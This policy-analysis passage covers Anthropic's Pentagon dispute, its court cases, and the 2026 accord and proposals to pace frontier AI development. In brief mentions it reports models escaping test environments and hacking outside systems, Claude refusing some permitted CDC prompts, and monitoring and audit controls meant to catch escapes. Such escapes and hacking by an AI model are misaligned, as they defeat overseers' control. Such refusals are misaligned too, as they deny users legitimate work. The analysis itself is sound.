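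The clause in OpenAI's contract is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal achieved something beyond its own contract. OpenAI got the Pentagon to accept a term close to the one Anthropic had asked for, when the refusal had made the subject front-page news. The timing does not prove that the refusal led to the clause, and the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave room for data that an agency says it collected by accident. The larger weakness is that the clause binds the Pentagon only when it uses OpenAI's models. The other companies accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald, and they have not published comparable terms. An agency that wanted to analyse purchased data could choose the supplier with the loosest contract.

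OpenAI's cloud-only contract may not keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model running elsewhere. OpenAI argues that such a weapon would have to carry the model on board, which the contract does not allow. The contract's ban on using the models to direct weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says this refers to the rules in force when it signed, so later changes cannot loosen the ban.

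Refusing once may also have made later refusals less effective. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they depended on one software company (Fortune, 2026). In May he called such dependence irresponsible and said the Pentagon now had several suppliers as well as open-weight models. A company that refuses in 2027 will face a customer that has prepared for refusal, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the Pentagon already runs on its own computers.

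### Whether a government may punish a refusal

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law behind the designation** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Result** | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |
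| **Main reason** | The government retaliated against a critic and had no sound basis for expecting sabotage | Weighing the risks of a new technology is the Secretary's job |
| **What followed** | The Pentagon said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and the judges differed on the danger. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. It also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after it made the designation, and that other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help with its Mythos model. The majority in Washington worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation,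 according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

That worry has some basis, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the military used a version with fewer restrictions and could test each model before installing it. A buyer who finds a product unreliable can also stop buying it, a much milder step than treating the seller as a saboteur.

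Both court cases concern the consequences Anthropic faced for refusing, not the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. In the California ruling, which went almost entirely Anthropic's way, the court described the department as free to buy AI from whomever it likes. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it described Anthropic's side of the balance as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in November.

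A penalty like this discourages other companies from refusing, even those that share Anthropic's view. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Both companies still went on to supply AI for the classified networks.

### Police face recognition and altered image models

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year to give Congress time to pass a law, and made the suspension indefinite in May 2021, when Congress still had not passed one. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until there was a national law.

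Police forces kept using face recognition from other companies. Clearview, which built its database from scraped photographs, told the BBC in March 2023 that American police had used it for nearly a million searches. Specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia had made no similar promise. The three companies that stepped back also gave up very little, since Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers. The 2020 pledges are therefore a poor test of what happens when a market's main supplier refuses, but they do show that a pledge can get a lot of attention and leave the market largely unchanged.

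A lawsuit restricted Clearview in a way that no competitor's pledge had. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent. In May 2022 Clearview settled such a case by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States and, for five years, to any police force in Illinois. But police can also get around limits on their own use of facial recognition. The Washington Post found in 2024 that police in Austin and San Francisco, which both restrict the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

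When a developer restricts an open-weight model, users don't need to find another supplier, because they can modify the model or keep using an earlier version. When Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, it included a filter against sexual images that users could disable by editing the code. For version 2, that November, the company removed most nude images from the training data, which users could not undo with a small edit. The Verge reported that many users were angry, and many stayed with the earlier versions. Hobbyists kept adapting those versions for years, including to make sexual images of real people who had not consented. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported finding nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images on one dark-web forum.

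After the company became more restrictive, people could still turn to its earlier release, which was free, good enough and impossible to recall. A developer that wants to prevent a use through this kind of restraint has to exercise it before first releasing something good enough for the people who want that use.

### Where restraint held

Sandberg compares many attempts to ban technologies. Governments failed to suppress margarine, strong encryption and recreational drugs. They had more success with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and with human cloning, though no ban was completely effective. The more successful bans tended to cover things that need large, expensive and visible facilities, that few people want, or that a single authority can control. Bans tended to fail where the technology was cheap and easy to hide, the incentives were strong and many parties had a say.

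Biological weapons are the most encouraging case for the idea that one party's restraint can spread. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and a treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. But it sacrificed little, because its commanders doubted that the weapons would be of much use and it already had nuclear ones. It also had a selfish reason to want other countries to stop, since germs might give poorer countries a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, and the treaty still has no enforcement body. Sandberg thinks that a strong taboo and broad political agreement have still limited the spread of the weapons, at least for now.

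Human reproductive cloning became a realistic prospect when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and most countries condemned or banned it. Sandberg argues that the ban succeeded simply because hardly anyone wants to clone a person. Researchers are also easier to restrain than criminals, because they need grants, colleagues and a good reputation. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

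In both cases the restraint applied to the people who would have used the technology. Armed forces are the main customers for biological weapons, and their governments signed the treaty. Few would-be parents were asking for clones. When a company pledges not to sell for a particular use, the customer still wants the technology and can buy it from another company. Military AI also has most of the features that Sandberg associates with failure. It runs on ordinary computers, armed forces want it badly, and companies beyond the eight on the Pentagon's list could supply it.

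### Talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain customers in the same way. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

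The talks have a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross as saying that this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before it was used on the battlefield. But interest in blinding lasers was low, whereas armed forces are spending heavily on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that an internal memo of 30 November sets out plans for such a command. It would begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the experts' text is due.

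Even a partial agreement could help a company that wants to refuse a use. Anthropic had to rely on its own judgement that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and the Pentagon answered that a private company should not decide such things. A supplier that could cite a rule its government had accepted would be in a much stronger position, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever the rule forbids.

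### Ethics programmes as a shield against law

In December 2019 The Intercept published *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* by Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted and funded the whole subject of ethical AI to avoid legal limits on their products. The article distinguished three possible policies: no regulation beyond voluntary principles, moderate rules that call for technical adjustments but don't much affect profits, and restrictive laws that curb or ban a technology. Ochigame argued that companies support the first two to prevent the third.

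Face recognition fits this account quite well. In March 2020 Washington State passed a law on government use of the technology. Microsoft supported the law, and a state senator employed by Microsoft had sponsored it. The law regulates police use, though civil liberties groups had wanted a halt. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint to Axios about safety pledges, arguing that companies should have pushed to turn them into law.

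The strongest reply is that an ethics programme can lead to law whatever its funders' motives. That happened with safety frameworks, which companies wrote before any law required them. A company that has published a standard also finds it harder to argue that the standard is impossible to meet. The Anthropic dispute is also hard to explain as an attempt to fend off regulation. A company that wanted only to look responsible and stay on good terms with the government could have signed a contract for all lawful uses, as Anthropic's rivals did. Anthropic refused two uses partly because it thought the law allowed too much.

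Ochigame could answer, largely correctly, that the laws on safety frameworks are the moderate kind, since they mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans. The rest of the charge can be tested in practice by whether a company will support a law that burdens it and also binds its customers. A surveillance law of this kind came close to passing. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have applied to those agencies regardless of which company's model they used to analyse the data.

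## Case report: the 2026 attempt to agree on a slower pace

In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers asked for AI development to slow down. Race models predict such a request, because if every company would prefer to go slower but loses by slowing alone, each should want a limit that also binds its rivals. The episode also tests whether a company can slow down alone, since two of the companies tried it on a small scale without waiting for a common rule.

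### From a letter to an accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,300. The programmer Simon Willison lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signers, so the letter had support from people who set the pace themselves.

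The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted in Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

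Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the request as one for mechanisms to slow down later. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A researcher who was happy with the present speed might still want those mechanisms, so the letter was easy to sign. The signatures are therefore better evidence that staff feared what was coming than that they wanted their employers to slow down in July.

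The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Coming from the head of a frontier developer, this is close to an admission that safety work is not keeping pace with capability work. Anthropic had always spent heavily on safety, and he now thought that spending was not enough.

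His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

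### What the White House accord contains

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is simply the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for all AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

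1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. This covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

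Suppose a company tests hacking agents in a sealed network, with an alarm that sounds if one of them reaches the internet. The alarm belongs to the first layer. The internal team sets it off to see whether anybody responds, and the outside auditor examines both the alarm and the team's tests. If the alarm fails, the board committee hears about it and asks when the company will repair it. These checks could catch the kind of failure that several signatories had reported that summer, when their models escaped from test environments.

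But each company designs its own first layer, so an auditor who assesses whether the controls work could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. The accord also sets no limit on speed, no penalties and no deadlines, and Gan's model predicts that such an agreement would have little effect on the race. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

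Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

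The rest of that day's events closely fit the parallel claim. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Basu notes that halfway through Altman's presentation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

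The accord may be so mild partly because all six companies and the president had to accept it. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, and although three or four of the signatories supported a slower race, the others may not have wanted one.

The accord would also be a weak remedy even if they all did. Audits might be enough to keep everyone at an agreed speed if the race is a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma would also call for penalties. The accord provides for audits but sets no agreed speed for the auditors to check.

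### What Amodei proposed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers based on five principles. He rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The table combines his outline with details from *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

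| Principle | What a developer would have to do | How it would slow the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers whenever it starts developing a model or puts one to use internally | Only for as long as the assessment takes |
| Testing and auditing | Let a federal agency or a government-licensed auditor examine its models and its security | Only for as long as the tests take |
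| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Hardly at all |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one | By up to 60 to 90 days for each such model |
| Pacing the frontier | Stop if a model reaches a capability threshold before its safeguards improve to match | Until the safeguards catch up |

The speed limit is the newest idea. Its purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Because the developer could keep working with its older model in the meantime, it would lose less than the full period. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

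w × (1 − 1/s) days of progress.

A 90-day wait sets a developer back 45 days if the model doubles the speed of research, about 68 days if it quadruples it, and about 8 days if it adds only 10%. So the wait sets developers back most when AI is accelerating research most, which is also when outsiders most need time to react.

The law would have to define "much stronger" carefully, or a developer could train a series of slightly stronger models, none of which triggers a wait. It might also use an unfinished model for research before the waiting period begins.

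The fifth principle resembles the promises to pause that several developers made in their safety frameworks and later weakened, but a government would enforce it on every developer. A few hours after Amodei's essay was published, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold.

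### What stands in the way

Because a joint pause might break antitrust law, the companies have asked for an exemption. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides leadership.

Agreements to delay models deserve suspicion because they can also keep prices high. Suppose three companies each charge $20 a month for a model, and better successors would force the price down to $10. An agreement to hold back the successors for six months would protect the public from any dangers they pose, but it would also keep the price at $20. A court would struggle to tell which result the companies wanted. An exemption limited to sharing test results and security flaws would carry less of this risk than one that let companies agree on release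 dates.

The companies would not need an exemption from competition law to obey a law that applies to all of them, because obeying a law is not making a deal with rivals. Competition law is therefore a much smaller obstacle to the law that Amodei outlined in November than to a voluntary slowdown. The companies might still want legal protection to share information about dangerous models quickly.

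China is harder to deal with because no American law binds its developers. Two consecutive 90-day waits, each delaying progress by 45 days, would cut three months from the lead that closed models have over the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. AISI estimated in July that this lead was only four to seven months in hacking.

Amodei proposes lengthening the US lead over China with export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and notes that Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Amodei's essay also welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

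The two parts of this strategy may also work against each other. Chinese officials have less reason to trust a partner that is restricting their supply of chips. But a country that expects to fall further behind might prefer an agreement to a race it is losing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, another signatory of the accord, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), so the American side has no common position to negotiate from.

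Investors are another source of pressure. Karpf, who agrees that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. The company was reportedly telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A common rule would make delay easier to defend to shareholders, because they could not avoid the delay by moving their money to a faster American rival.

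Even if the law and investors supported a slowdown, companies would have to know that their rivals were really slowing down. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would have to find out when training ended, which projects used the model afterwards, and whether those projects were meant to improve capabilities or safety. That purpose could be hard to determine, because the same model may help with both in a single afternoon.

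Evaluators with employee-like access could read internal records and question the engineers, which is much better than relying on published reports. But companies keep secrets even from their own employees, so this access might not reveal a project that managers wanted to hide. Anthropic's evaluators can reassure rivals about Anthropic, but no company gets the reassurance it needs to hold back unless the others let evaluators in too.

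Altman and Brockman propose monitoring perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure it during training, so a regulator could learn about a strong model long before its release. But the figures are comparable only if every company uses the same text and method. Perplexity also doesn't capture many of the abilities a model gains in later training or when thousands of agents work together.

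### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that favour it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although OpenAI's leaders had published similar ideas the same day.

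Compliance costs are the most plausible way for Anthropic to benefit. If the required assessments and audits cost $100 million a year, a start-up with $200 million to spend would lose half its budget, while Anthropic took in that much about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. But the proposals are aimed at companies that train frontier models, which a start-up of that size could not do. The accusation would be more convincing if Congress extended the same duties to smaller developers.

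The speed limit is hard to explain as regulatory capture. In the version Anthropic is trying on itself, only a model that "advances the frontier" triggers a wait. A company in second place could keep using its best model while the leader waited, so the rule would shrink the leader's advantage. A company trying to protect its lead would not choose this rule unless it expected to lose that lead soon.

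Defenders of common rules can also accept that companies want them for selfish reasons, as firms do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If each company would rather spend another two months on testing but is afraid to do so alone, a rule that gives everyone two months helps both the companies and the public. A company's self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of its proposal, but not enough reason to reject it outright.

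On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's bill with the November outline.

| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
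|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Evaluators who need no licence | A federal agency or government-licensed auditors |
| When the government can block a model | After showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | When a model reaches a threshold without matching safeguards |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The second row matters most because it determines who bears the burden of proof. If test results were inconclusive, as Anthropic's were when it tested for biological knowledge, the leaked bill would let the developer go ahead because the government could not prove an imminent catastrophe. The November outline would require the developer to improve its safeguards first.

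Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. On all three points, Amodei's outline is closer to what the critics wanted. He also wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued, a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. This suggests that public criticism can change what a company asks for. But an essay is easier to change than a bill, and lobbyists may still settle for weaker terms in private.

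Some safety advocates object to Amodei's whole strategy. He calls it a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals feel pressure to copy it. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. If he is right, one company can improve its rivals' conduct without a common rule.

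Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He calls the best practices so far "still woefully inadequate" and adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they think it will help them get hired. If so, rivals may be responding to an exaggerated picture of what recruits want.

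### What had changed by early December

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

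These delays count against at least the strongest form of the claim that competing developers cannot slow down alone. Postponing the start of training delays the capability itself, not just its release. Anthropic also delayed without waiting for a law, and after it had weakened its promise to pause.

The size of the delay is more consistent with the claim. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but its effect on public safety is modest. If all the labs in Gan's scenario took six weeks longer over the dangerous period, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72%. Individual companies can apparently slow down by weeks, while the risks they describe might call for a delay of months or years.

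The delays may also slow developers less than they seem to. A developer that postpones pretraining can use the idle computing power to serve customers or to train its existing models further. It may also make up some of the lost weeks by shortening other stages.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators and plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, a large number even compared with the 2025 estimate of about 600 technical safety researchers worldwide. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. If the model doubled the speed of research, the wait would delay that research by seven days.

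The accord has so far produced less that outsiders can measure. Stan reported a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, which is the first clear test.

No law limits the pace of frontier development. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve the chances of a bill. Trump could still veto it, and he has resisted new safety rules all year. In June, Anthropic's chief, Amodei, compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who is so slow that he takes a full day to say hello. Six months later, the companies had changed their training schedules without waiting for a new law.

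### Telling restraint from positioning

A company that only wants to look responsible would do many of the same things as one that is truly worried. To tell them apart, observers need to look for actions that a sincere company would be much more likely to take.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. If 95% of sincere companies would publicly support a common rule, and 80% of companies that are merely positioning themselves would do the same, seeing that support should raise the observer's estimate only to 54%. But if 60% of sincere companies would accept a costly delay, compared with 20% of the others, seeing the delay should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a six-week delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay or a signature.

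The delay would be even stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm the reason for it. A company might postpone training because its chips arrived late and then call the delay caution. Anthropic's evaluators could settle this by publishing what the company did with the six weeks, including whether it had finished the security work when training began. Their reports will also be more credible if some findings embarrass the company.

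A developer's lobbying can also show whether it wants a common rule. If it does, it should support a strict bill even when a weaker one is more likely to protect its business, and it should keep supporting the strict bill after falling behind. It should also accept legislation without an antitrust exemption, since a statute would remove most of the need for one.

The hardest test would come if a rival released a much better model while Anthropic or OpenAI was still holding back. Anthropic's framework would then allow it to stop waiting. If Anthropic still waited because its safeguards were not ready, its restraint would be hard to explain as positioning.
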